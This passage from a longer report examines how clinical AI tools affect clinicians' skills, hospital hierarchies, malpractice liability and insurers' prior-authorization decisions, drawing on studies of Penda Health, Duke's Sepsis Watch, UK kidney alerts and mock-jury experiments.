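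The best sign that clinicians learn from AI advice comes from a language-model assistant used in routine care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied the assistant at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where it checked the record as the clinician worked and interrupted only for serious problems. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the 39,849 visits found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Clinicians did not reliably act on its warnings at first, and the benefit depended on Penda coaching them. Over time, those with the assistant set off fewer serious warnings to begin with, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes.

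This doesn't prove that the clinicians' skills improved, because they might simply have learned what to type to avoid the assistant's warnings. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, also helped to run the study. Many of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors and so perhaps more to learn. Still, the design is promising for teaching because clinicians make a decision first and then immediately find out what was wrong with it and why. The colonoscopy software, by contrast, points to a polyp before the doctor has had a chance to find it alone.

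One of the Danish radiographers learned in a similar way. Radiographers are trained to take images, not to interpret them, but this one had started comparing the AI's written reasons with the X-rays, outside their official duties, and enjoyed being able to see what was wrong with a knee.

### How hospitals try to preserve skill

Hospitals are adding safeguards to protect physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees. The Scandinavian hospital still makes new doctors practise reading and drawing scans in their first months, usually with a senior radiologist beside them.

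At the Danish breast-screening hospital, the head of department noticed after about a year that junior radiologists were losing training cases to the AI. The hospital responded by restricting the AI to low-risk cases so that trainees could develop their skills on the more complex ones. But a radiologist who never reads easy, normal mammograms may form a distorted idea of what normal looks like.

The Norwegian researchers recommend nearly the opposite, giving AI to trainees first because trainees find more polyps with it. The two policies are compatible because the tools do different things. A Norwegian trainee using the AI still examines the whole bowel, and the software adds marks to the picture. In Denmark, the AI did a reading that a radiologist would otherwise have done, so the trainee lost that practice.

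Some doctors think the worry is exaggerated. At a conference that Tanner covered, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, described a similar worry from the past. Older surgeons feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it.

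That is one surgeon's recollection, but medicine clearly does discard skills without harm. The comparison still fails, because a keyhole surgeon performs the operation and can see when it is going badly, while a doctor who stops reading scans loses the ability needed to notice that the AI has misread one. It would hold only if the AI became so reliable that nobody needed to check it, or if something other than the doctor did the checking.

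Hospitals therefore have to decide which skills are worth preserving. Eric Poon of Duke Health raised this question at the same conference and observed that clinicians already feel uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a partial answer from two physicians, Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that doctors must keep responsibility for treatment, because only they can weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome. This would preserve the doctor's role, but treatment also depends on diagnostic skill, since a doctor who cannot tell whether a diagnosis is sound will struggle to judge how much risk to take in treating it.

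AI is most likely to strengthen a doctor's judgement when the doctor commits to an opinion first, has the time and evidence to look into a disagreement, and later finds out who was right. The chest radiologists had the first two but rarely the third. AI is most likely to replace a doctor's judgement when it takes over the case, or when it gives its answer first and the doctor has only a few seconds to approve it. These conditions affect skill more than whether the software advises or acts. A purely advisory tool can weaken a doctor's judgement if the doctor stops looking before reading the advice, while software that acts alone does not if it handles only tasks nobody needs to practise, such as sorting images into the right order.

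Hospitals could measure the loss of skill by switching a tool off on some days, as the Polish centres did, and comparing their doctors' results over several years. But if the tool works, patients on those days get a worse examination, and doctors might find that as hard to justify as making patients wait for a human drawing. For reading scans, hospitals can instead test doctors on old images with known outcomes. That doesn't work for the manual part of a colonoscopy, because doctors can't steer the camera in a recording.

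## Who gains and who loses authority inside the hospital?

A decision tool supplies advice that people used to get from a colleague, so it can change how much they depend on that colleague. A trainee who gets an antibiotic recommendation from the tool has less need to phone a consultant. A nurse who has seen the same recommendation can ask the trainee why the patient is getting something else. Doctors can therefore lose some of their professional dominance without losing any clinical autonomy.

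### Seniors, juniors, nurses and pharmacists

Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the role of professional identity*, reviewed 131 studies of decision support from 2010 to 2023. Many of the tools helped with prescribing, and only some used AI. The reviewers counted the studies that reported each kind of threat or gain to clinicians:

| What the tool affected | Studies reporting a threat | Studies reporting a gain |
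|---|---|---|
| Control, autonomy, responsibilities and role | 58 | 15 |
| Skill and expertise | 15 | 11 |
| Relationship with patients | 17 | 18 |

Threats outnumber gains almost four to one for control, while the other two rows are fairly even. Part of the gap is probably because researchers interviewed physicians in 60 studies and nurses in only 23. If a tool moves some control from doctors to nurses, researchers who mostly interview doctors will mostly record the loss. The count also gives one worried interviewee the same weight as a whole worried department.

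In one study, junior doctors usually accepted the computer's choice of antibiotic but had to override it when a senior colleague preferred another, and the seniors saw the tool as a threat to their authority. In another, senior doctors refused to "surrender" to the software, while juniors felt more autonomous because they depended less on their seniors, so the juniors' gain was largely the seniors' loss.

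It is less clear whether the juniors became more independent. Some accepted computer-generated doses without checking them, and so depended on software instead of a consultant. Some senior doctors kept their position by treating the tool as a teaching aid and telling juniors to consult it when in doubt, so the seniors still decided when its advice mattered.

Nurses and pharmacists more often saw these tools as an opportunity. Nurses in one study thought a well-designed tool could help them argue for a treatment by giving them an objective assessment of the patient to point to. In another study, a tool helped staff nurses manage more complicated cases on their own. Pharmacists used such software to show doctors what pharmacists could do. At one site, doctors came to rely on pharmacists to sort out complicated warnings about their orders.

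Nurses can lose discretion too, though. One nurse complained of needing further approval to order something that seemed clearly indicated. *Navigating Clinical Decision Support Systems in Emergency Medical Services* (Puaca, Nord and colleagues, 2025) reports on Swedish ambulance nurses observed in simulated emergencies, as part of a project to develop an AI tool for sepsis. The nurses trusted technical systems to assist their reasoning but became sceptical when the output required them to compromise their own judgement. Doctors say much the same. The study was small, with four simulations and two group interviews.

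Ackerhans and colleagues found that doctors' sense of threat stayed fairly constant from before a tool was introduced through its long-term use, while nurses and pharmacists often came to see the tool as a support. They mostly compared different studies at different stages, so this is weak evidence that anyone's views changed. Only six of the 131 studies found a statistical link between a sense of threat and whether clinicians accepted or used a tool.

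### One kidney alert, two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in kidney function, often in people already ill with something else. A national inquiry in 2009 found that only half of the care for it in the UK was good and that up to one in five episodes were avoidable. NHS England then required every acute hospital to install a detection algorithm in its laboratory software by March 2015. The algorithm compares the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, with the patient's earlier level and grades any rise from stage 1 to stage 3. It is much simpler than modern AI, but it is a good case for studying how a compulsory tool affects the people around it.

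*Dismembering organisation* (Bailey, Pierides and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Association for Clinical Biochemistry organised a project group of clinical biochemists, kidney specialists and laboratory software companies to write the rule. But the patients were on all kinds of wards, where few staff knew much about the condition.

In *Implementation of clinical decision support to manage acute kidney injury*, Bailey, Hunt and colleagues (2019) studied two neighbouring teaching hospitals, X and Y, through 49 interviews and about 150 hours of observation.

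Hospital X relied on an advanced electronic record. Each alert appeared in a banner that stayed on the screen, with a checklist of eight tasks, such as testing the urine and stopping certain blood pressure drugs. A working group of doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and computer staff decided not to make the checklist compulsory, because they feared that staff would stop reading alerts. One manager had watched junior doctors skip past pop-ups "as fast as they can". The group assumed that most doctors and nurses would complete the checklist anyway, but staff did so in only a minority of cases.

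The work then moved to pharmacists and nurses. Pharmacists reviewed the drugs of every patient with an alert. Each ward named a nurse every day to make sure somebody completed the checklist. This was often the ward coordinator, who already had the whole ward to organise.

Brisley, Bailey and Blakeman (2025), in *From the manager's point of view*, describe how staff experienced this at what appears to be the same hospital. The hospital ran training events for ward teams, but attendance fell over the year and junior doctors stopped coming altogether. The organisers responded by arranging more meetings for nurses. When one speaker seemed to suggest that nurses could do much of the checklist, several people in the audience were furious. A senior nurse guessed that colleagues went so long without a drink on 12-hour shifts that their own blood tests would set off the alert. Even so, the hospital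 recorded fewer and less severe cases on the wards that took part.

Hospital Y had a weaker computer system and hired people to make up for it. A team led by specialists designed an algorithm that was more sensitive than the national one. The hospital estimated that the national algorithm missed about 10% of true cases, while its own wrongly flagged about 5%. It accepted the false alarms because two specialist nurses checked every result. They discarded the false alarms, put coloured stickers on patients' notes for doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and toured the wards daily to prompt treatment.

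Bailey and colleagues use the term "algorithmic work" for what people do to keep an algorithm functioning, as opposed to caring for patients. For example, the algorithm cannot grade a patient who has no earlier blood test on record, so somebody has to search old notes or phone other hospitals. At Hospital Y, a specialist nurse could judge whether the search was worthwhile, or help start urgent treatment without it. At Hospital X, nobody in particular had this job.

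The same national policy had different effects on nurses at the two hospitals. Nurses at Hospital Y gained authority because they decided which warnings counted and advised ward teams that included doctors, while nurses at Hospital X only gained extra tasks. This was largely because Hospital Y had created a paid role for the extra work and put an expert in it. The Hospital Y nurses' authority was fragile, because two nurses covered more than 800 beds and were already under pressure to spend their time on other things.

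The comparison is rough because the researchers observed Hospital X for 28 days and Hospital Y for only nine. They also reached staff through the teams running the projects, so critics were probably underrepresented.

### Nurses who phone the doctor

In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina started using Sepsis Watch, an AI system Duke had developed from the records of 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, the system estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis within four hours. Rapid response nurses, who specialise in patients whose condition suddenly worsens, monitor these estimates on a tablet from elsewhere in the hospital. When the estimated risk is high, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that the team completes the standard tests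 and treatments.

One hospital had nurses watch the app because its senior doctors had no time to watch another one, according to PS News (2023). Another sent its sepsis alerts to nurses because they often have the most contact with patients, Brooks reported for Relias Media.

The arrangement went against the usual hierarchy, in which doctors evaluate nurses and not the reverse. A nurse now raised a diagnosis that a senior doctor might have missed, then tracked whether the doctor's team followed the guidelines.

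Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses had learned to make their calls acceptable to the doctors by covering several patients in one call, avoiding the change of shift and mentioning something from the chart to show that they had prepared. Some asked how the doctor was, to find out whether it was a good time to talk.

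If the doctor disagreed, the nurse went along with the doctor. "They are the physician," one said, explaining that the doctor knew the patient while the nurse was looking at a computer screen. This reason is sensible as well as deferential, but the system is meant to catch patients before they look ill, and another nurse complained that doctors held off treatment because a patient looked stable. If nurses always defer to what doctors see at the bedside, the hospital loses much of the benefit of an early warning.

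The doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One said that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, reliably brought a call an hour later, which suggests that the system was partly responding to the doctor's own suspicion of infection. Another imagined "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down on the department but thought the extra vigilance was probably good. Doctors admitted that they ignored pop-ups more readily than a phone call from a person.

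Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call the nurses' diplomacy "repair work". In their view, a new system breaks existing working relationships, which someone must mend before the system can function. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, which Elish and Watkins argue hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue. Nurses also had to answer doctors' questions about software they could not explain. One of them, Sarro, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

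The nurses Sandhu and colleagues interviewed were prouder of the role than this suggests. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients, and welcomed the chance to "use my mind in a different way". Both accounts can be right, since the new job can be more interesting than the old one and still involve a lot of unrecognised tact. Neither account comes from complete outsiders, as four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the programme, and Elish co-wrote the Duke team's own report, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

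After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call when a doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says the share of patients who got the recommended sepsis care within three hours has doubled since the launch. This before-and-after comparison shows that doctors followed the guideline more often, but it doesn't show whether more patients survived.

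The evidence on survival is better for a different system. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* reports that deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced the system. Nurses reported telling the doctor about the concern in about 55% of cases, and in those cases patients got antibiotics sooner. The nurses' messages may have sped up treatment, but nurses may also have been quicker to speak up about patients who were obviously ill.

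Some Duke doctors thought Sepsis Watch would be more useful in community hospitals than in their own department. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, have since tested the model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. In May 2025 Duke introduced a second model, which predicts deterioration in adults more generally, and by April 2026 it was extending that model across its hospitals. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis warning tool that grew out of research at Johns Hopkins University, according to epocrates. The tool's lead researcher says no other cleared device looks for sepsis before a clinician suspects it. Any hospital that buys such a tool has to decide who will pass its warnings to doctors.

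### A new medical elite?

Freidson expected medicine to split into doctors who set the rules and doctors who follow them. Brisley and colleagues cite a stronger version from Harrison and Dowswell, who argued in 2002 that evidence-based standards gave medical elites "control over the rank and file" in order to protect the whole profession.

The kidney alert fits this only in part. A small group set a rule for every hospital in England, but that group included scientists and software companies as well as doctors. Hospital Y's specialists had written their own rule before the national one became compulsory, and the hospital used theirs, so there was more than one elite. Neither group had much control over ordinary doctors, who could skip the pop-ups at Hospital X.

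The checklist burdened nurses more, so the clearest division at Hospital X was between the people who designed the response, many of them senior doctors, and the nurses who had to make sure it was carried out. That looks more like the old dominance of doctors over nurses than a split within medicine. In their wider review, Ackerhans and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which doctors kept control of care by handing routine tasks to others.

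At Duke, a team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists built Sepsis Watch, along with software for tracking how well the department performed. This gave the team the kind of power that Light and Levine expected, because whoever holds the data can define good practice. But the emergency doctors could still disagree with a warning, and their complaints changed the procedure. Ackerhans and colleagues also cite research by Bernardi and Exworthy, which found that clinicians who double as managers used their standing to promote a technology only when it addressed their colleagues' concerns. If that is typical, the doctors who choose AI tools still partly represent the doctors who use them.

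A survey covered by Fierce Healthcare suggests that many doctors do not feel represented in decisions about AI tools. This shows a gap between the people who choose the tools and the doctors who use them, but corporatization could explain the gap just as well, since the people choosing may be managers.

Some of the people gaining authority are doctors. American physicians have been able to qualify in clinical informatics, the specialty concerned with medical software and data, since 2013. A few large hospital systems have appointed a physician as chief health AI officer, including Sara Murray at UCSF Health and the kidney specialist Karandeep Singh at UC San Diego Health. These posts come close to what Freidson had in mind, because they give a doctor a say over the tools other doctors must use. Wolinsky's test would be whether these doctors permanently stop seeing patients.

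An elite of this kind can also use its authority on behalf of ordinary doctors. In 2021, before taking the San Diego post, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model that the records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet it set off alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Any ward doctor could have complained that the alarm was useless, but proving the point against Epic took doctors with access to the data and the training to analyse it.

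## Who is blamed when a doctor and an AI tool disagree?

Even when a hospital lets its doctors reject an AI tool's advice, the fear of being sued can give them a strong reason to follow it. If a doctor overrules the tool and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can tell a jury that the tool was right. Doctors often mention this fear in interviews, and experiments with mock juries suggest that it is justified.

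### What a patient has to prove

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them care, failed to do what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and injured them as a result. A wrong diagnosis alone does not prove that failure. For example, a radiologist who misses a brain bleed so faint that most radiologists would miss it has still met the standard.

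An AI alarm complicates this, because a careful radiologist looks again after a warning. How much weight the warning deserves depends on how often the alarms are false. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people with stroke symptoms, of whom 100 have bleeding in the brain. The software flags 95 of those 100 and 60 of the 900 without a bleed. About four in ten alarms are then false, and a radiologist has to overrule dozens of them to do the job properly. If the radiologist rightly overrules 59 alarms and wrongly overrules one, only the patient whose bleed was missed has a reason to sue, and the jury hears only about that correct alarm.

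### Mock juries and the "AI penalty"

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested how jurors react in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine, and gave them written cases in which a patient or family was suing a radiologist. One radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, which led to irreversible brain damage. Another had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died after being treated too late. The researchers asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

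Each participant got one of five versions at random. The first did not mention AI. In the other four the radiologist had used an AI tool, which had either missed the problem too or flagged it, and the researchers told some participants how often the tool made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed:

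| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed and used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About a third |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the family when the AI had flagged the tumour, again more than when the AI had missed it. Bettelheim (2026) reports both figures in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

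Agreement from the software helped the radiologist little, since the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance in groups of this size. The radiologist fared about 17 points worse when the software disagreed. Bernstein called this an "AI penalty" and suggested that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

Participants who learned the AI's error rate judged the radiologist less harshly. Bettelheim reports that this was true even when the AI had contradicted the radiologist, presumably because a juror who knows that many alarms are false can see why a doctor would dismiss one. The fall from a half to a third when the AI had also missed the bleed may have a different cause. Participants who learned that the tool rarely misses anything may have concluded that this bleed was very hard to see.

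An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults supports the same conclusion. It varied whether an AI tool recommended standard or unusual treatment and whether the doctor accepted the advice. Doctors who follow AI advice to give an unusual treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many of them think, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Together, the two experiments suggest that agreeing with the software is usually legally safer for doctors.

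The percentages are poor forecasts of real verdicts. Participants read a short text and answered alone, without hearing the expert witnesses who establish in real trials what a competent radiologist would have done, and without having to agree on a verdict with others. The set-up was probably harsh on doctors in general, because more than half of the participants went against the radiologist even when the story involved no AI, whereas American doctors win most of the malpractice cases that reach a jury. The differences between versions are more trustworthy, because everyone with the same case read much the same story apart from the AI. However, they come only from radiology, where AI is unusually common.

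Few courts have ruled on how AI changes a radiologist's liability, so there is little to check the mock-jury results against. Most malpractice cases end in private settlements and the others take years, which is why the researchers used invented cases. The results can still matter for settlements, since lawyers settle based on what they think a jury would decide.

### Looking twice

The same team then changed how the radiologist worked in a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, which used only the brain bleed case. The hypothetical patient had symptoms of a stroke, which can come from a clot or a bleed. A drug that dissolves clots helps patients with a clot but can be disastrous for those with a bleed. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the radiologist in the scenario missed the bleed, the patient got the drug,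 and the bleeding became worse.

The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to read one of two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again after the AI had flagged it. Both radiologists concluded that there was no bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. The 53% is close to the share who blamed a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so a second look may remove most of the extra blame.

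The second look showed jurors that the radiologist had made an effort, but it didn't help the patient in this story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. A radiologist who glances at the scan for two seconds before opening the AI's result could claim the same credit for effort. The incentive to read first is still a good one, because doing so also helps doctors keep using their own judgement.

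Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices will have to weigh the extra time that reading twice takes against the lower legal risk. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed were already too rushed to look into the AI's marks, and hospitals often buy AI to make reading faster. If a manager decides that doctors will open the AI's result first, reading takes a little less time, but the doctors bear the extra legal risk.

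### The incentive to order another scan

A radiologist who has looked carefully at a spot that the AI flagged on a lung scan, and is 99% sure it is harmless, can say so in the report or recommend a follow-up scan. If the radiologist reports that the spot is harmless and is right, nobody notices that the patient was spared a scan. If the radiologist is wrong, the patient may die, and the record will show that the AI flagged the spot. If the radiologist recommends the follow-up scan, the insurer pays for it, the patient worries for some weeks, and the radiologist loses almost nothing.

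Doctors call it defensive medicine when they order a test mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that when a radiologist disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong, "this will be used against you". The patient then bears the discomfort of extra tests, and everyone pays for them through the cost of healthcare.

Some of those extra scans are worth having. If a follow-up scan costs $300 and one flagged spot in 100 is cancer, it costs $30,000 to find each cancer, which many people would think cheap. If only one in 1,000 is cancer, it costs $300,000 to find each one, and 999 people have needless radiation and worry. A doctor acting for the patient would treat the two cases differently, but a doctor thinking about a lawsuit has much the same reason to order the scan in both.

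A false alarm about a brain bleed is worse because the treatment decision can't wait. A radiologist who defers to it may keep the clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient who needs it, while the clot goes on killing brain tissue. That patient could also sue, but the harm looks like the natural course of a stroke, so the family may never learn that a false alarm contributed.

The experiments measured jurors' opinions rather than doctors' behavior, and no one has yet measured well how many scans doctors order for fear of contradicting AI. Bernstein presents this kind of ordering as a concern. The New York emergency clinicians who skipped the Wells criteria ordered scans partly for fear of lawsuits, even though no software was flagging possible missed diagnoses.

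Interviews would probably miss a loss of freedom like this, since the hospital's policy would still let the doctor overrule the software.

### The price of having the final say

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that doctors also attract blame because people see them as controlling the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". According to Bettelheim, the researchers observed that people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it or the regulators.

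Whether this shift in blame is undue depends on how much control the doctor really has. A radiologist who confirms hundreds of results in a workday has very little control compared with one who can reopen the scan, look at older images and spend ten minutes on it, though both formally have the final say.

Software companies can use the doctor's final say as a defence. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a term protects both the doctor's clinical autonomy and the company's money, so doctors who insist that AI must only advise them are asking for the arrangement that makes them easiest to blame.

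Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. For now, though, healthcare providers remain liable in most American states, Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). He also describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents.

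### The proposed shield for doctors

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product that the doctor used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or technology company requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for any harmful errors.

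The AMA was already campaigning in 2023 to limit doctors' liability for AI, according to HIT Consultant (2023). The new call builds on a framework from late October that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in contracts, which determine whether the seller or the customer pays when a patient sues.

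The AMA holds that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. This is persuasive when the doctor could not have known about the problem. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check what data it used. A triage system might rank a patient as less urgent before any doctor has seen them. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that nobody should expect doctors to prevent AI from causing harm when so much of its development and use is outside their control.

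The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, has published principles on AI. According to Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association, who spoke to Law360, they make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Ehrenfeld wants liability to be shared. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen was surprised by the federation's emphasis on doctors. He would put some liability on developers and on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly.

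The best argument for the federation's view is that someone needs a reason to check the tool's advice. If doctors cannot lose a lawsuit for accepting bad advice, their only remaining reasons to look for mistakes are conscience, reputation and the licensing board. These matter a lot to most doctors, but they may matter less at the end of a long shift, with a tool that is almost always right.

A shield could also leave injured patients without compensation. Doctors carry malpractice insurance, and patients' lawyers know how to bring claims against them. A patient suing a software company may need to prove what went wrong inside a model that nobody can fully explain, and the company may be small and uninsured. The AMA's insurance requirement is meant to prevent this, but a legislature could pass the shield without it. Patients would then bear the cost of their injuries, apart from what their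 own health and disability insurance covered. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, so insurers will cover at least some of these products.

Much would depend on what "as intended" means. Developers commonly write that a doctor must review every output independently. Read strictly, that would deny protection to a doctor who accepted a wrong recommendation without noticing the error, while a loose reading would protect a doctor who simply clicked "accept". Lawyers would argue over this phrase instead of the standard of care, and it isn't clear that doctors or patients would benefit.

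The shield has a more basic problem as a defence of clinical autonomy. It covers harm that an AI product causes, but in both of Bernstein's experiments the AI was right and the harm came from the mistake of the radiologist it contradicted. The proposal as reported would not help that radiologist. Because it would protect doctors who followed the software when it was wrong but leave those who overruled it to face the jury, it would give doctors a stronger reason to agree with the software than they have now, unless the law also protected those who overrule a tool after a proper review and record why.

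The disclosure requirement would probably help doctors who disagree with a tool more. Radiologists can tell a jury how often a tool raises false alarms only if somebody has measured it, preferably at their own hospital. Hospitals want developers to do most of this monitoring. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

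## Do insurers and employers use AI to control doctors?

An AI tool can restrict doctors who don't use it themselves. For example, a back specialist may choose a treatment without consulting any software, then have to wait while a program run by the insurer or its contractor checks the order. Under Light's theory of countervailing powers, payers tighten control when they distrust doctors, and the other parties organise when payers go too far. American insurers' use of AI is a good test of that theory. There is much less evidence about employers, although they have more direct power over doctors.

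### How software checks an order

Prior authorization is an insurer's requirement that it approve a treatment before paying for it. For example, a doctor may want to inject a steroid near the spine of a patient with back pain, but the insurer covers the injection only after four weeks of other treatment have failed.

1. The doctor's staff see that the injection is on the insurer's list and send a form with the diagnosis, the visit notes and any scans.
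2. The insurer's software searches the notes for evidence that the patient meets each condition.
3. If it finds everything, it can approve the request without anyone looking.
4. If something is missing, such as the dates of the physical therapy, a nurse or doctor working for the insurer reviews the file, often with the software's summary or recommendation beside it.
5. After a refusal, the treating doctor can send more evidence, ask to speak to the insurer's doctor, or appeal.
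6. When the clinic sends its bill, software checks it again. The insurer may refuse to pay, or pay for a cheaper service than the one on the bill, which doctors call downcoding.

The insurer decides what goes on the list, what the conditions are and how the software treats a missing date. A doctor can therefore make a sound decision and still get a refusal because the therapist's records are at another clinic. The refusal formally applies only to payment, so the doctor remains free to give the injection, but few patients can pay for it themselves.

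### Why insurers want to check

Doctors paid a fee for each service earn more by doing more, and some of what they do is useless. Surgeons went on performing keyhole surgery for arthritic knees after a well-known trial found it no better than a sham operation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives this surgery as one example in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* to explain why it has started requiring approval for some treatments. CMS adds that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and that some providers bill for expensive skin substitutes and nerve stimulators that may not help the patient.

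Schlesinger (1997), in *Countervailing Agency*, proposed that the doctor should act as the agent of the individual patient and the health plan as the agent of society. On this view, somebody ought to question the doctor's decisions, because a treatment that slightly benefits one patient may be a poor use of everyone's money. But a private insurer can keep some of what it doesn't spend, so it has its own financial reasons to refuse coverage.

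Software makes it worthwhile for insurers to question more of doctors' decisions. Suppose a manual review costs $50, and one review in twenty prevents a $400 treatment. Each review then saves an average of $20 in treatment costs, so the insurer loses $30. If software cuts the cost of a review to $5, the insurer gains $15 each time and has a reason to review treatments it didn't review before. Cheaper reviews could also help doctors if they mostly led to instant approvals.

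### Denials, appeals and lawsuits

The best figures on denials come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own insurance. These plans reported denying about 3.2 million requests in 2023, roughly 6% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed just under 12% of the denials, and the plans reversed about 82% of the appealed denials.

Federal inspectors reviewed a sample of denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is a much better estimate of how often plans wrongly refuse care than the reversal rate on appeal, which is about four in five. People probably appeal their strongest cases, and an appeal often succeeds because it includes a document that the first request lacked. With millions of denials a year, a 13% error rate still means that plans wrongly refuse care to a great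 many patients.

None of these figures separates decisions made with AI from the rest. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center say that the limited evidence points to higher denial rates and larger cuts in care when insurers use AI in prior authorization, but that little is known about its accuracy. In a 2025 American Medical Association survey that Undark reported, 61% of doctors worried that AI would increase denials of care they thought necessary. This result is a better measure of their distrust of insurers than of the software's effects.

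UnitedHealth and Cigna both face lawsuits over alleged denials by AI, as a former insurance executive notes in Health Care Uncovered's *Democrats Move to Stop the WISeR Model*. The UnitedHealth case, which began in 2023, concerns a program that predicts how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The families suing allege that the company cut off payment based on these predictions, and that it reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth says the program only guides its staff. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families continue to argue that the company had broken its contract with patients.

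The 90% figure covers only denials that patients appealed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, about two of every 1,000 denials led to an appeal, and we can infer almost nothing from the figure about the other 998.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple program compared the test on each bill with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it, and passed the mismatches to a doctor to sign. Cigna disputes the account and says the process sped up payment for routine tests. If ProPublica's figures are right, an insurer can overrule doctors in bulk without advanced AI, and a doctor's signature on a refusal doesn't show that the doctor looked at the case.

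### Medicare's experiment with AI review

Traditional, government-run Medicare had rarely required doctors to get approval in advance (prior authorization). In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the programme's history. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, points out that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced the pilot within days of celebrating a pledge by private insurers to cut back on prior authorization.

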